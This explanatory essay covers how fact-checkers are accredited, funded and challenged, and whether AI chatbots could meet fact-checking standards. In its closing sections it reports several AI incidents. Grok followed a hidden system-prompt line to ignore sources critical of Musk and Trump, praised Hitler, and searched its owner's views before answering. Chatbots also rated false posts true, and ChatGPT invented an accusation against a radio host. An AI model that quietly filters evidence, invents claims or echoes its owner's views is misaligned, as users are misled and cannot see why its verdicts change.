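A conversation gives a chatbot further chances to persuade. In the experiments behind *Just the Facts* (2026), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4 for three rounds. Such conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but He and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which language models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it."

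*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with a chatbot built no lasting skill at telling true news from false. In one of its examples, a participant was 60 percent confident that an authentic report about voting in Kyrgyzstan was fake. After the chatbot supplied some background, the participant was 100 percent sure that the report was real. That was the right answer, but a user who becomes certain so easily would be misled if the background were wrong.

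Some of Grok's and Perplexity's answers on X probably mislead people in this way. Glauser reports that the two bots judged as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes called misleading. Some of those notes may have been mistaken, but where they were right, the bots had called false posts true. In He and colleagues' studies, this kind of error raised people's trust in the falsehood. A general suspicion of chatbots doesn't seem to be enough to protect readers, so they would have to check the particular answer.

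## How fact-checkers are accredited and how errors are put right

Few readers can redo a fact-checker's research, so the profession has outsiders inspect its methods and certifies the outlets that pass. The main scheme is the Code of Principles of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida. *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020) records that 35 organisations from 27 countries signed the code when it came out in 2016. Outside assessors began checking signatories in 2017. By then, Facebook had said it would rely on the code for its fact-checking programme.

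### The 31 criteria

Signatories voted for a stricter code in 2019, and since April 2020 applicants have had to meet 31 criteria instead of 12. The table summarises the criteria, based on IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* and *Lignes directrices pour les candidatures* (2023), a French translation of the guidelines for applicants.

| Part of the code | Criteria | What an applicant must show |
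|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 6 | Legal registration, a unit that does only fact-checking, regular output, at least 75% of checks on matters of public interest, no control by a state or party |
| Non-partisanship | 5 | The same standard for every speaker, no undue concentration on one side, no support for parties or policies |
| Sources | 4 | Enough links and detail for a reader to repeat the check, primary sources where possible, more than one source for each key point |
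| Funding and organisation | 5 | Every funder that supplies 5% or more of revenue, who controls the editing, staff biographies, a way to reach the editors |
| Method | 6 | A published method, claims chosen for their reach and importance, evidence on both sides, an attempt to contact the speaker |
| Corrections | 5 | A public policy, open corrections that reach the original audience, a notice that readers can complain to the IFCN |

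"Regular output" means at least 26 fact-checks in the previous six months, or 52 in a year where the country already has five signatories.

The criterion on concentration doesn't require equal numbers of checks for each party. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who led the revision, told Poynter that matching the numbers when one side makes more checkable claims would be "nonsense" and create a false balance. The assessor therefore has to judge what counts as undue concentration. The guidelines list warning signs, such as regularly guessing at a speaker's motives, relying on anonymous sources without good reason, or accepting official statistics without looking at how officials produced them.

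### One application, start to finish

An applicant submits evidence for each criterion. The IFCN then picks an assessor, normally a journalism professor or senior journalist who knows the country, and requires them to declare any conflicts of interest. The assessor marks each criterion and makes a recommendation. In 2020, each applicant paid a $200 fee, and the IFCN added $150 to cover the assessor's $350.

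Susca (2018) did this for The Journal FactCheck, part of an Irish news site, which wanted to renew its status under the old 12 criteria. Ireland had just voted in a referendum on abortion, and the ten fact-checks the outlet submitted included claims from both campaigns. It described a hiring policy that excluded members of political parties. It also described correcting a fact-check in which it had misjudged a commentator's claim about primary-school admissions because it hadn't looked closely enough at a government report. It changed the verdict, apologised to the commentator, put a note on the article and announced the correction on social media.

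Susca accepted the evidence on 11 of the 12 criteria, each time with the same one-sentence comment. The remaining criterion required staff biographies. The outlet had told the IFCN that it published them, but Susca opened a few fact-checks at random and couldn't find biographies for two of the authors. Susca recommended "Accept with edits" and marked the criterion as met after the outlet put up a page of biographies.

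This kind of inspection is useful, and the random look at a few articles caught an error in the application form. But none of the 12 criteria required Susca to check whether the ten verdicts were right. The 2020 code added random sampling of fact-checks, and assessors now usually have to choose between "compliant" and "non-compliant".

After the assessor reports, the IFCN's advisory board votes. In 2020 it had 15 members, but only the 11 from signatories voted on applications, and approval took six votes. Members can't vote on their own organisation, and the result is final. Because the voters are fact-checkers themselves, they know the work well, but they may also be reluctant to expel a colleague or admit a competitor. The published assessment is some protection, because anyone can compare the assessor's comments with the outlet's website. The IFCN also publishes the list of signatories,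 so readers can spot an outlet that displays the badge without being a signatory.

### Refusals, complaints and removals

The IFCN accepted 81 applications in 2020, 58 of them renewals, and rejected more than 15, or roughly one in six of those it decided. Some of the rejected applicants had ties to a state or a party, and others had published too little or sourced their work poorly. Some had governments that wouldn't let them register legally, so the code can exclude outlets in the countries that most need fact-checkers. The board can waive some criteria, and in 2020 it let one applicant keep its funders off its website because naming them could have put people in danger.

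By 2024 the scheme had more than doubled in size, to 182 signatories in 57 countries, according to *As threats grow fact checkers double down on standards IFCN report finds* (2025). The IFCN reviewed 226 applications that year and certified 116. Some of the other 110 may still have been under review when the year ended. Reviews took about six months on average, down from as long as ten but still far longer than the 45 days of 2020. Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checking outlet, reported that the IFCN had stopped taking new applications to clear the queue and reopened them in January 2024.

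To save work, the IFCN now reviews signatories every two years instead of every year once they have passed five renewals. Most of them probably change little in that time, but an outlet with a new owner could keep the badge for nearly two years before an assessor looked at it again.

The IFCN's *Our Complaints Policy* describes what happens when a signatory breaks the code. For a small breach, the IFCN talks to the outlet in private. For a larger one it publishes a statement, and for a serious one it can suspend the outlet while the outlet fixes the problem or the IFCN investigates. Its last resort is to withdraw signatory status, after which the outlet can't reapply for two years. Read literally, the policy allows withdrawal only if the violation is very serious, the outlet deliberately hid information when it applied, and the two sides failed to agree on a remedy. An outlet that applied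 honestly and later became openly partisan would seem not to meet these conditions, although it could fail its next renewal.

Orsek and Ozsoy counted 167 complaints about 11 signatories between April and December 2020, a large share of them from one source about one signatory. The IFCN judged 14 complaints legitimate and passed them to assessors, but opened no formal investigation that year. It asked StopFake, a Ukrainian outlet, to reapply early because of concerns about its non-partisanship, and then approved the application. The 2025 announcement contains no figure for removals. It describes a tighter complaints system that discards frivolous submissions, partly to protect fact-checkers from organised harassment. A reader objected in the comments that the public can't see the complaints at all. Both concerns are reasonable, and the IFCN could address them by publishing an anonymised list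 of complaints with its reason for dropping each one.

Most of the 2020 complaints were about individual fact-checks and had little to do with the code. The IFCN doesn't rule on individual fact-checks, and its policy states that it "is not an appeals body". Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has to persuade the outlet that published it, or complain to a press regulator if the outlet belongs to one.

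### The European network

European fact-checkers wrote a second code in 2022, and 44 of the 45 organisations that voted approved it (European Fact-Checking Standards Network [EFCSN], 2022). The network had 60 members at the end of 2024. Some outlets belong to both the EFCSN and the IFCN, and Full Fact's *International networks* explains the charity's two certificates. The next table compares the IFCN's rules with the EFCSN's *Code of Standards*.

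| | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Required output | One fact-check a week for six or twelve months | Four a month for a year |
| Outside assessors | One | Two, neither of whom knows who the other is |
| Decision | Six votes on the advisory board | Two-thirds of the voting members of the governing body |
| Length of membership | One year, or two after five renewals | Two years |
| After a refusal | Apply again after three months (2020 rule) | Appeal within a month, with new assessors |
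| After expulsion | No application for two years | No application for three to five years |

It is better to have two assessors work separately, because the governing body can then see where they disagree. The EFCSN also asks existing members from the applicant's country for their opinion, which adds local knowledge but may also let local rivalries influence the decision. A member must report a significant change of ownership within a month, and the governing body can then order an early renewal.

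The European rules on mistakes are stricter too. A member must add a correction note to the publication that contained the error. If the mistake changes the conclusion, the note must also explain how it happened, and the member must share the correction through the same channels as the original. Members publish a record of their corrections and have someone other than the author edit every investigation. Under EFCSN's *Compliance and Enforcement*, the governing body won't normally look at a complaint about a single article, but if the article seriously breaches the code, a reviewer can tell the member to correct it within seven working days.

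The EFCSN admits in its code that neither its assessors nor its governing body can verify what members disclose about their money, so it relies on punishing members it later finds to have lied. Honest disclosures can also be used against members. The EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) reports that Albanian media outlets used the published accounts of Faktoje, a member, to question its independence while it was checking claims about protests. The EFCSN was defending one of its own members, and its statement doesn't address the outlets' accusations one by one. But it reports similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe, often by people who disclose nothing about their own funding.

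### What a certificate leaves untested

Both codes cover how an outlet works. An assessor can check whether an article links to its sources, but doesn't research the claim again. Snopes and PolitiFact read Ben Carson's sentence about "anyone" caught in voter fraud in opposite ways, and two outlets that disagree like this could both satisfy every criterion.

The IFCN has good reasons to stay out of individual cases. An assessor paid $350 can't repeat months of research. A central body that could overrule verdicts would become the arbiter of every political dispute its members touched, and governments would try to control it. Researchers also have no agreed set of correct verdicts to test against. But the IFCN could still have members recheck a random sample of each other's claims without seeing the published verdicts, as Allen and colleagues did with three professionals, and publish how often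 the results matched. Without such figures, a reader can't tell whether certified outlets make fewer mistakes than others.

The line between method and verdict is also hard to hold when a platform cuts the audience of whatever a signatory rates false.

### Three disputes

In September 2018 the liberal site ThinkProgress ran an article with a headline claiming that Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, "said he would kill Roe v. Wade". Kavanaugh had not said that. ThinkProgress inferred it from one statement at his confirmation hearing and another in an earlier speech. The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine that was a signatory and a Facebook partner, rated the claim false, and Facebook limited the article's reach. ThinkProgress complained that a political opponent was censoring it.

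On a literal reading the magazine was right, since the headline reported an inference as a statement. ThinkProgress's stronger complaint was that one verb in its headline kept readers from seeing an argument about constitutional law. The IFCN's rules did little to help either side. Its current guidelines don't count a media company's editorials and opinion articles against that company's fact-checking unit, so a magazine with strong politics can still qualify.

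A year later, Health Feedback, a site where scientists review health claims, checked videos promoted by the anti-abortion group Live Action and rated them inaccurate. The videos claimed that abortion is never medically necessary. Two of the doctors who had reviewed the evidence held positions with groups that support abortion rights, and Health Feedback hadn't told its readers this. Four Republican senators protested to Facebook, which took the labels off while the IFCN investigated. The IFCN found that the failure to disclose fell short of its standards, but let Health Feedback remain a signatory.

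The code worked better here because the complaint was about disclosure, which it covers. Readers were entitled to know about the doctor's strong views, although those views didn't prove the verdict wrong. The current code requires signatories to disclose any interests of their sources that could reasonably seem to affect the evidence.

The third dispute was between Lead Stories, an American signatory, and The BMJ, one of the world's leading medical journals. In November 2021 The BMJ published a whistleblower's account of poor practices at a company that had run some of the trial sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. Opponents of vaccination shared it widely. Lead Stories published a fact-check arguing that the problems didn't discredit the trial, and Facebook began to warn users that the BMJ article was missing context. The journal's editors wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg calling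 the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". They pointed out that Lead Stories had not identified any factual error in the article, and complained that it had refused to change anything.

Lead Stories was rebutting the false claim that the article had exposed the whole trial as worthless. People sharing the article had made that claim, but the label was applied to the journal. The code requires fact-checkers to apply the same standard of evidence to every speaker, but it has no rule for deciding which speaker a verdict should penalise.

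### When the person checked goes to court

American courts have given little help to people who object to a fact-check. Candace Owens, a conservative commentator, sued Lead Stories and USA Today over fact-checks of her posts about how officials counted Covid-19 deaths. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2021, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision in 2022.

The television journalist John Stossel sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and the organisation behind Climate Feedback, a sister site of Health Feedback, over labels on two of his videos about climate change. One label led to a page that rated a claim about forest fires which Stossel said he had never made. A federal court in California dismissed the suit in 2022, holding that calling a process a fact-check doesn't make the resulting label a statement of fact that someone can sue over. The ruling is somewhat at odds with how fact-checkers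 present their work, and it supports Adair's admission that a rating is partly subjective.

Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., sued the Poynter Institute and Facebook, arguing among other things that the warning labels were false advertising. A federal appeals court rejected its claims in 2024.

These rulings protect small outlets, which could not afford to check powerful people if every "false" rating might lead to a trial. They also leave correction almost entirely to the outlet that made the error.

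AI companies have had some success with a different defence, which is that they warn users their systems can be wrong. ChatGPT made up an embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters in an answer to a journalist, and Walters sued OpenAI. A Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, partly because ChatGPT carries such a warning and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer. That defence would be harder to make for a system that a company advertised as a fact-checker, or whose verdicts triggered labels on other people's posts.

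### Could an AI system pass?

No AI system could become a signatory today, if only because the code was written for organisations that check facts and do nothing else. Its criteria are still a good list of what people expect from a fact-checker. The table sorts all 31 criteria by how well they would fit a chatbot that can search the web.

| Part of the code | Could meet as written | Would need changing | No counterpart |
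|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Registration, regular output, no state control, statement on state money | Only does fact-checking; 75% of checks on public matters | – |
| Non-partisanship | Same standard for every speaker, disclosure of interests | No support for parties or policies; rules for staff | No concentration on one side |
| Sources | All four criteria | – | – |
| Funding and organisation | Funders, owners, a way to make contact | Who controls the editing | Biographies of the authors |
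| Method | Evidence on both sides, same standard for evidence, invitation to submit claims | Published method; contacting the speaker | Choosing claims by reach and importance |
| Corrections | Public policy, link for complaints to the IFCN, parent company's own policy | Which mistakes the policy covers; corrections that reach the original audience | – |

By this sorting, a chatbot could meet 19 of the criteria, nine would need changing and three have no counterpart. Some of the 19 are counted generously. For example, a chatbot can easily link to sources, but the study of Google's AI summaries found that the linked pages don't always support the claims.

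Testers can hold AI to a higher standard than people on equal treatment of political parties. An assessor reviewing a newsroom has to compare different claims by different politicians. A tester can give a chatbot the same claim a thousand times, attribute half of the copies to a Democrat and half to a Republican, and count how often the verdict changes. The test would have to leave out claims whose truth depends on the speaker, such as "I never voted for that bill." Any consistent difference on the remaining claims would be hard to excuse.

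The three criteria without a counterpart all assume that an editor or author exists. Users decide what a chatbot checks, so there is no editor to follow a rule about balanced selection. The nearest substitute would be for the company to publish a breakdown of users' questions by topic and party. It could also name the people who approve the system's instructions, in place of biographies.

An AI agent could email a senator's office to ask for evidence before each verdict, but if it did so for every user's question, the staff would soon stop reading the messages. Speakers could instead publish their evidence where every checker could find it.

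### Correcting thousands of answers

When The Journal got the school admissions wrong, it had one article to fix, but an AI system writes a new answer for each person, so there is no single page to correct. Most chatbot answers are also private, so the person who would object to a false verdict, usually its subject, may never learn of it.

AI systems also judge claims on a much larger scale. If only 5 percent of the answers to the roughly 1.5 million requests that researchers counted on X were wrong, that would be 75,000 wrong verdicts, more than three times the number of fact-checks PolitiFact published in its first 15 years. Trials like Full Fact's help show what kinds of mistakes occur but correct very few of them.

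Chatbots sometimes improve their answers once better evidence appears, as Grok did when a community note exposed the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport. But under the European standard, that would not count as a correction, because the people who saw the error would not see the new answer.

A company could instead handle a serious error like a product recall. When a user's complaint, a new fact-check or a random audit revealed the error, software would search stored conversations for other answers about the same claim. A person would review the corrected answer, and the company would then send it to everyone who had received the wrong one. Most of Grok's replies on X have few readers, so a second reply in the same thread would reach many of the people affected.

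To issue such recalls, the company would have to keep people's questions, which many users would rather it deleted. The matching would sometimes go wrong, as Lee and colleagues' software did, and some users would receive corrections to things they had never asked about. A company might sensibly start with errors that could harm someone's health, vote or reputation.

One advantage of AI is that a company can change a model or its instructions for everyone at once, while an editor who finds a bad habit in a newsroom has to retrain each reporter. But the change can cause new errors elsewhere, so somebody has to test the whole system again.

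### Testing the answers themselves

Outsiders can measure an AI system's accuracy directly by asking it any number of test questions. Human fact-checkers don't have to pass such a test to be accredited. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes some institutions to evaluate systems before release and others to judge their statements afterwards. Systems would be expected to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system should have been able to recognise as such. This is fairer than demanding that every statement be true, because a chatbot that accepted a forged document that had fooled every expert would be mistaken but not negligent. It would probably be negligent if it ignored the airline's denial and repeated the rumour about the cargo plane.

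Evans and colleagues recognised the main danger, which is that political interests could capture whoever judges the truth and use the standard for censorship or propaganda. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers only what the government buys, but it makes officials the judges of neutrality. The IFCN, by contrast, refuses to accredit any organisation whose editorial work a state controls.

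Journalists have run the largest outside tests so far. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries review about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Full Fact's daily questions about British civic matters in 2026 also recorded how answers change over weeks, which a single round of testing can't show.

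An audit for accreditation would need a random sample of the answers that real users receive. Suppose a company reports an error rate of 5 percent, and the auditor wants to confirm it to within one percentage point, with the usual 95 percent confidence:

answers needed = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

If three professionals spent half an hour each on every answer, as in Allen's study, the audit would take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. A large AI company could easily pay for that.

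Deciding what counts as an error is harder. Allen's three professionals all agreed on only 49 percent of articles, and on the rest an auditor couldn't say which answers were wrong. An audit limited to claims on which all three agree would need about 3,700 answers to find 1,825 usable ones, and it would measure accuracy on the easier claims. For contested claims, the auditor could compare the system with several professionals, as Renault and colleagues did, and check whether the system reports the disagreement.

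An IFCN review takes about six months, and AI companies often release a new model within that time, so an AI system's certificate could be out of date soon after the IFCN issued it. Continuous sampling would suit AI better than an annual inspection, and it would have to cover the product people use as well as the version for programmers.

An AI scheme would also need different judges. If AI companies voted on each other's applications, as fact-checkers do, a handful of direct competitors would decide who was accredited. Fact-checkers could judge instead, and they would know the work, but some would be judging a product that may replace them. Another model is the Journalism Trust Initiative, a certificate for news media launched by Reporters Without Borders. Separate accredited certifiers carry out its inspections, and its requirements already cover automated content. The IFCN planned a full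 review of its code for 2025 and 2026, which was to consider how generative AI challenges the current standards.

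## Who pays for the arbiter and who can change its verdicts

The International Fact-Checking Network requires its signatories to name their main funders. Meta has been the biggest funder for many of them. It pays outside fact-checkers to rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, then decides what happens to those posts. In 2025 Meta closed the programme in the United States.

### How a rating became a penalty

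Meta's software flags posts that may be false, using signals such as comments that express disbelief, and Meta may show these posts to fewer people before anyone has reviewed them. Fact-checkers choose which flagged posts to check, or find posts of their own. They research each post and give it one of six ratings, and Meta applies the consequences. The table gives the rules for countries outside the United States, from Meta's *How fact-checking works* and *Fact-Checked Misinformation*.

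| Rating | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| False, Altered | Adds a notice, shows the post to far fewer people, stops recommending it and bars it from advertisements |
| Partly False | The same, with a smaller cut in audience |
| Missing Context | Adds a notice, stops recommending the post and bars it from advertisements |
| Satire, True | No label or restriction |

Meta penalizes accounts as well as posts. Under its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, anyone who repeatedly posts material rated False or Altered has all their posts moved lower in people's feeds for 90 days. Pages, groups and websites that persist lose the ability to advertise and earn money. Meta extended account-wide penalties to individual users in *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021).

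Meta wrote the definitions of the ratings, but promises in *Content ratings fact-checkers use* not to change a rating once a fact-checker has given it. It can still cancel a rating's effect, as it did when it removed the labels from Live Action's abortion videos after senators protested.

Meta also exempted politicians' speech from rating under the programme, although many fact-checkers had started out by checking politicians. Its money therefore paid for work on hoaxes and ordinary users' posts, and may have drawn newsrooms towards that work. As Meta's funding shrank in 2025, the share of fact-checkers who worked mostly on political claims rose from 11 to 19 percent, and the share who worked mostly on non-political falsehoods fell from 31.4 to 24.1 percent. This shift is consistent with the funding having influenced what newsrooms checked, though elections and staff cuts could also have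 caused it.

### Meta's reason and the fact-checkers' reply

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced on January 7, 2025 that the company would end its American fact-checking programme. He said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created, especially in the United States. He added that complex moderation systems make mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1 percent of posts would affect millions of people. Sanders and Catalanello (2025), in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, objected that the programme did not remove posts. They were writing for PolitiFact, one of the ten American partners that lost their contracts.

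More than a hundred fact-checking organisations replied in the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). They pointed out that Meta had required the network's certificate of non-partisanship and praised its rigour. Meta's staff had decided how far to demote posts and how to label them, and had ignored suggestions for less intrusive labels.

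The magazine Reason (2025) called this defence misleading, because the fact-checkers knew that a "false" rating would limit a post and Meta paid them for ratings. Reason's argument is stronger, since fact-checkers chose which posts to rate "false", and so who was penalised, even though they did not set the penalty. The letter is more convincing about Meta's share of the blame, because if the penalties were too harsh, Meta could have softened them without ending anyone's contract.

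It is harder to settle whether the ratings were politically biased, because Meta released little data about the programme. Indicator reviewed more than 100 of PolitiFact's checks for Meta and found that only about 21 percent concerned politically sensitive posts, while a similar share concerned spammy hoaxes about politicians. Even a partisan checker would have had few chances to be unfair in that sample, but people tend to remember the political cases. In an earlier Meta survey of users who had seen the warnings, 63 percent thought Meta applied them fairly.

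Politics clearly affected the timing. Donald Trump, who had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg, was about to return to office. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump answered, "Probably, yeah." Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, agree that the motive was political but add that the programme never achieved trust or scale. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, told Fortune (2025) that the programme had been much less controversial outside the United States. Meta kept it there, with the same ratings and accreditation. A difference between governments explains that choice more simply than bias among American fact-checkers, though they may be more biased than others.

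### What fact-checkers live on

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) gives the newest figures, from 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta supplied an average of 34.3 percent of revenue in 2025, down from 45.5 percent in 2024, and grants replaced it as the largest source, at 46.2 percent. The averages for all the sources add up to about 128 percent, probably because each one covers only the organisations that entered a figure for that source.

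The answers from individual participants are easier to interpret. Eighty-five organisations estimated how much of their 2025 revenue came from Meta's programme.

| Share of revenue from Meta | Organisations |
|---|---|
| 76–100% | 18 |
| 51–75% | 14 |
| 26–50% | 25 |
| 10–25% | 15 |
| Under 10% | 3 |
| Not sure | 10 |

If Meta ended the programme everywhere, 32 organisations, more than a fifth of those surveyed, would lose over half their income. Kessler, the former Post columnist, told Vera Files, a Philippine fact-checking outlet, that fact-checkers should not rely so much on "the whims of one entity", but many have little choice. Across the whole survey, which could not include outlets that had already closed, 76 percent called their finances vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3 percent had cut staff.

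Some of those closures followed directly from the platforms' decisions. Logically Facts, an Irish-based outlet, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its income from Meta and TikTok, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026). More than 30 projects stopped that year and 10 started. The total was 437 in June 2026, about 4 percent lower than a year before, so most fact-checkers have survived. Many of them never depended on Meta, since only about a third of active projects were in its programme in early 2025, according to the Lab's *2025 census* (2025).

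AI companies have not replaced the lost money. Only four of the surveyed organisations (2.9 percent) had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5 percent the year before. Almost none of the organisations charge readers, and chatbots use their articles as evidence. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that Angie Holan, who now directs the International Fact-Checking Network, complained at its 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models. An AI company that relies on fact-checks has a practical interest in keeping fact-checkers in business, but each company would prefer that someone else paid for it.

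### Pressure in both directions

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, which replaced its fact-checkers in the United States, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The public could not see any notes during the test, and the 14 fact-checking organisations in Meta's programme in the region kept their contracts. But Meta wrote that a full launch would mean "transitioning our third-party fact checking program", according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). Meta gave no date and left out Brazil, its largest market in the region.

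Meta's own Oversight Board had warned in March 2026 that notes were not an adequate substitute outside the United States. The board also expected cuts to fact-checking to hurt the notes, because contributors would have fewer reliable sources to cite. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, emphasised this point in its protest. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), a report by the AFP news agency carried by the Buenos Aires Times, linked the timing to a run of right-wing election victories in the region. AFP is one of Meta's paid partners there.

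Community Notes also covers different posts from the old American programme. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3 percent of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025 carried a note. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the old programme did. Both figures can be right, because fact-checking outlets no longer choose which posts Meta labels based on what they think most needs checking.

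European officials, by contrast, have pushed platforms to fact-check. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*, the two companies agreed under EU pressure in August 2026 to fact-check false claims about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, after a surge there left nearly 100 people dead. A platform that adjusts its arbiter to suit each government is at least responding to someone outside the company, but neither fact-checkers nor users control that arrangement.

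### When the government gives the verdict

Some governments skip the platform's partners and judge claims themselves. In April 2023 India amended its internet rules to let a government fact-check unit identify posts about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such a post up risked losing its protection from liability for what users write. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations sued.

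In January 2024, two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed over a rule that let India's government fact-check online statements about itself. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck it down, partly because it made the government a judge in its own cause, while Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it. The government named its fact-checking unit in March, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September, the third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel. He found the words "fake or false or misleading" too vague, and saw no reason to apply this test to statements about the government online but not in print.

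The ruling removed the government's power to turn its fact-checks into takedowns, but the government could still publish them, as its Press Information Bureau had done since 2019.

Under Singapore's falsehoods law, in force since October 2019, any minister who considers an online statement of fact false and believes that acting is in the public interest can order the person who posted it to publish a correction. The original post can usually stay up beside the correction, and the recipient can appeal to the minister and then to the High Court. Refusing to comply can lead to a fine or prison. The first order went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician, over a post about the government's influence on state investment companies. The minister may well have been right about the facts, but the correction readers saw came from a party to the dispute.

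American officials have mostly acted against people who judge claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard. It also imposed conditions on the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, that made it harder for the combined company to use ratings like NewsGuard's. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the commission was punishing protected speech. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the State Department had told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in areas including fact-checking and content moderation, and to seek grounds for refusing those who had taken part in "censorship". The administration presented these steps as a defence of free expression, but they make it riskier to publish verdicts that the government dislikes.

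In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 29.2 percent of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from their governments in 2025, and 20.4 percent had faced legal action over their journalism. But the organisations are spread over dozens of countries, so if a government silences one, those elsewhere can keep publishing.

### One instruction, every verdict

An AI company can change its system's verdicts for every user at once. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. PolitiFact's editors can also change a rating, as they did with Obama's jobs claim, but in that case readers could compare the old article with the new one. If an AI company edits the system prompt, later answers will differ and nothing in them will show why.

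Grok, the most-used fact-checker on X, provided four examples in 2025.

| Month | What Grok did | How xAI explained it | What xAI then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Followed an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had added the line without approval | Removed the line |
| May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts | Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt | Published its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and promised reviews of changes and round-the-clock monitoring |
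| July | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | A code update had activated old instructions for 16 hours, which led Grok to echo extremist posts | Apologised, removed the code and published the new prompt |
| July | Searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions | The model had inferred that it should match its company's views | Told Grok to rely on its own analysis |

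The February instruction is the most relevant to fact-checking. It removed evidence about two named people, one of whom owned the company, without telling Grok what to conclude. A user would have seen only an answer with sources. People discovered the instruction because it appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning.

xAI blamed an employee, an unauthorised change, old code and the model's own reasoning. Some of the pressure on Grok came openly from the top, though. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false" and said he was working on it. Before the Hitler posts in July, xAI had also instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

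Publishing the prompts was an improvement because it let The New York Times run successive versions of the instructions on the same 41 political questions. The newspaper found that by July 11 the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them. Answers on about a third, mostly social issues, had moved left, so even xAI did not fully control the result. But outsiders can't confirm that the published text is the one in use, or learn from it how the company trained the model. In the MechaHitler case, the faulty instructions came from separate code.

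It is also hard for owners to impose their wishes on a model that has to cite evidence. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, March 2026) found that Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, which Musk has disparaged, and noted that X's head of product had started correcting Grok in public. Musk could presumably have ordered xAI to block those sites, but Grok would then have had worse evidence for its other answers.

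These incidents came to light because they were crude. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot the same 1,000 questions every day, and about 50 verdicts change by chance. If a new instruction reversed ten more, the auditor would see about 60 changes, which would not stand out because chance alone moves the daily count up or down by about seven. If all ten reversals concerned one politician, they would be obvious, but only to an auditor who grouped the questions by subject and had asked enough questions about that politician.

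Grok may also have weakened Community Notes, a check that X's users control. Glauser reports that Renault and colleagues saw submissions fall substantially when the Grok bot launched in March 2025. Volunteers may have seen less need for notes once a bot answered in seconds, though the timing could be a coincidence.

### Neutrality by order

President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "ideologically neutral", which means they do not favour ideological dogmas, and their developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see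 them.

Most fact-checkers could accept the first principle. The second is the problem, because the order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and its main complaints are about the left. The order cites a real error, in which an AI system changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. But a company that wants federal contracts has a clear reason to remove left-wing slant and much less reason to look for right-wing slant.

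The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their policies. The rules mainly require sellers to supply documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and to give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. This is milder than having officials grade answers, and disclosing prompts would help expose changes like the one in February 2025. The weakness is that the contract has an agency judge complaints, and that agency answers to a president who is the subject of many contested claims.

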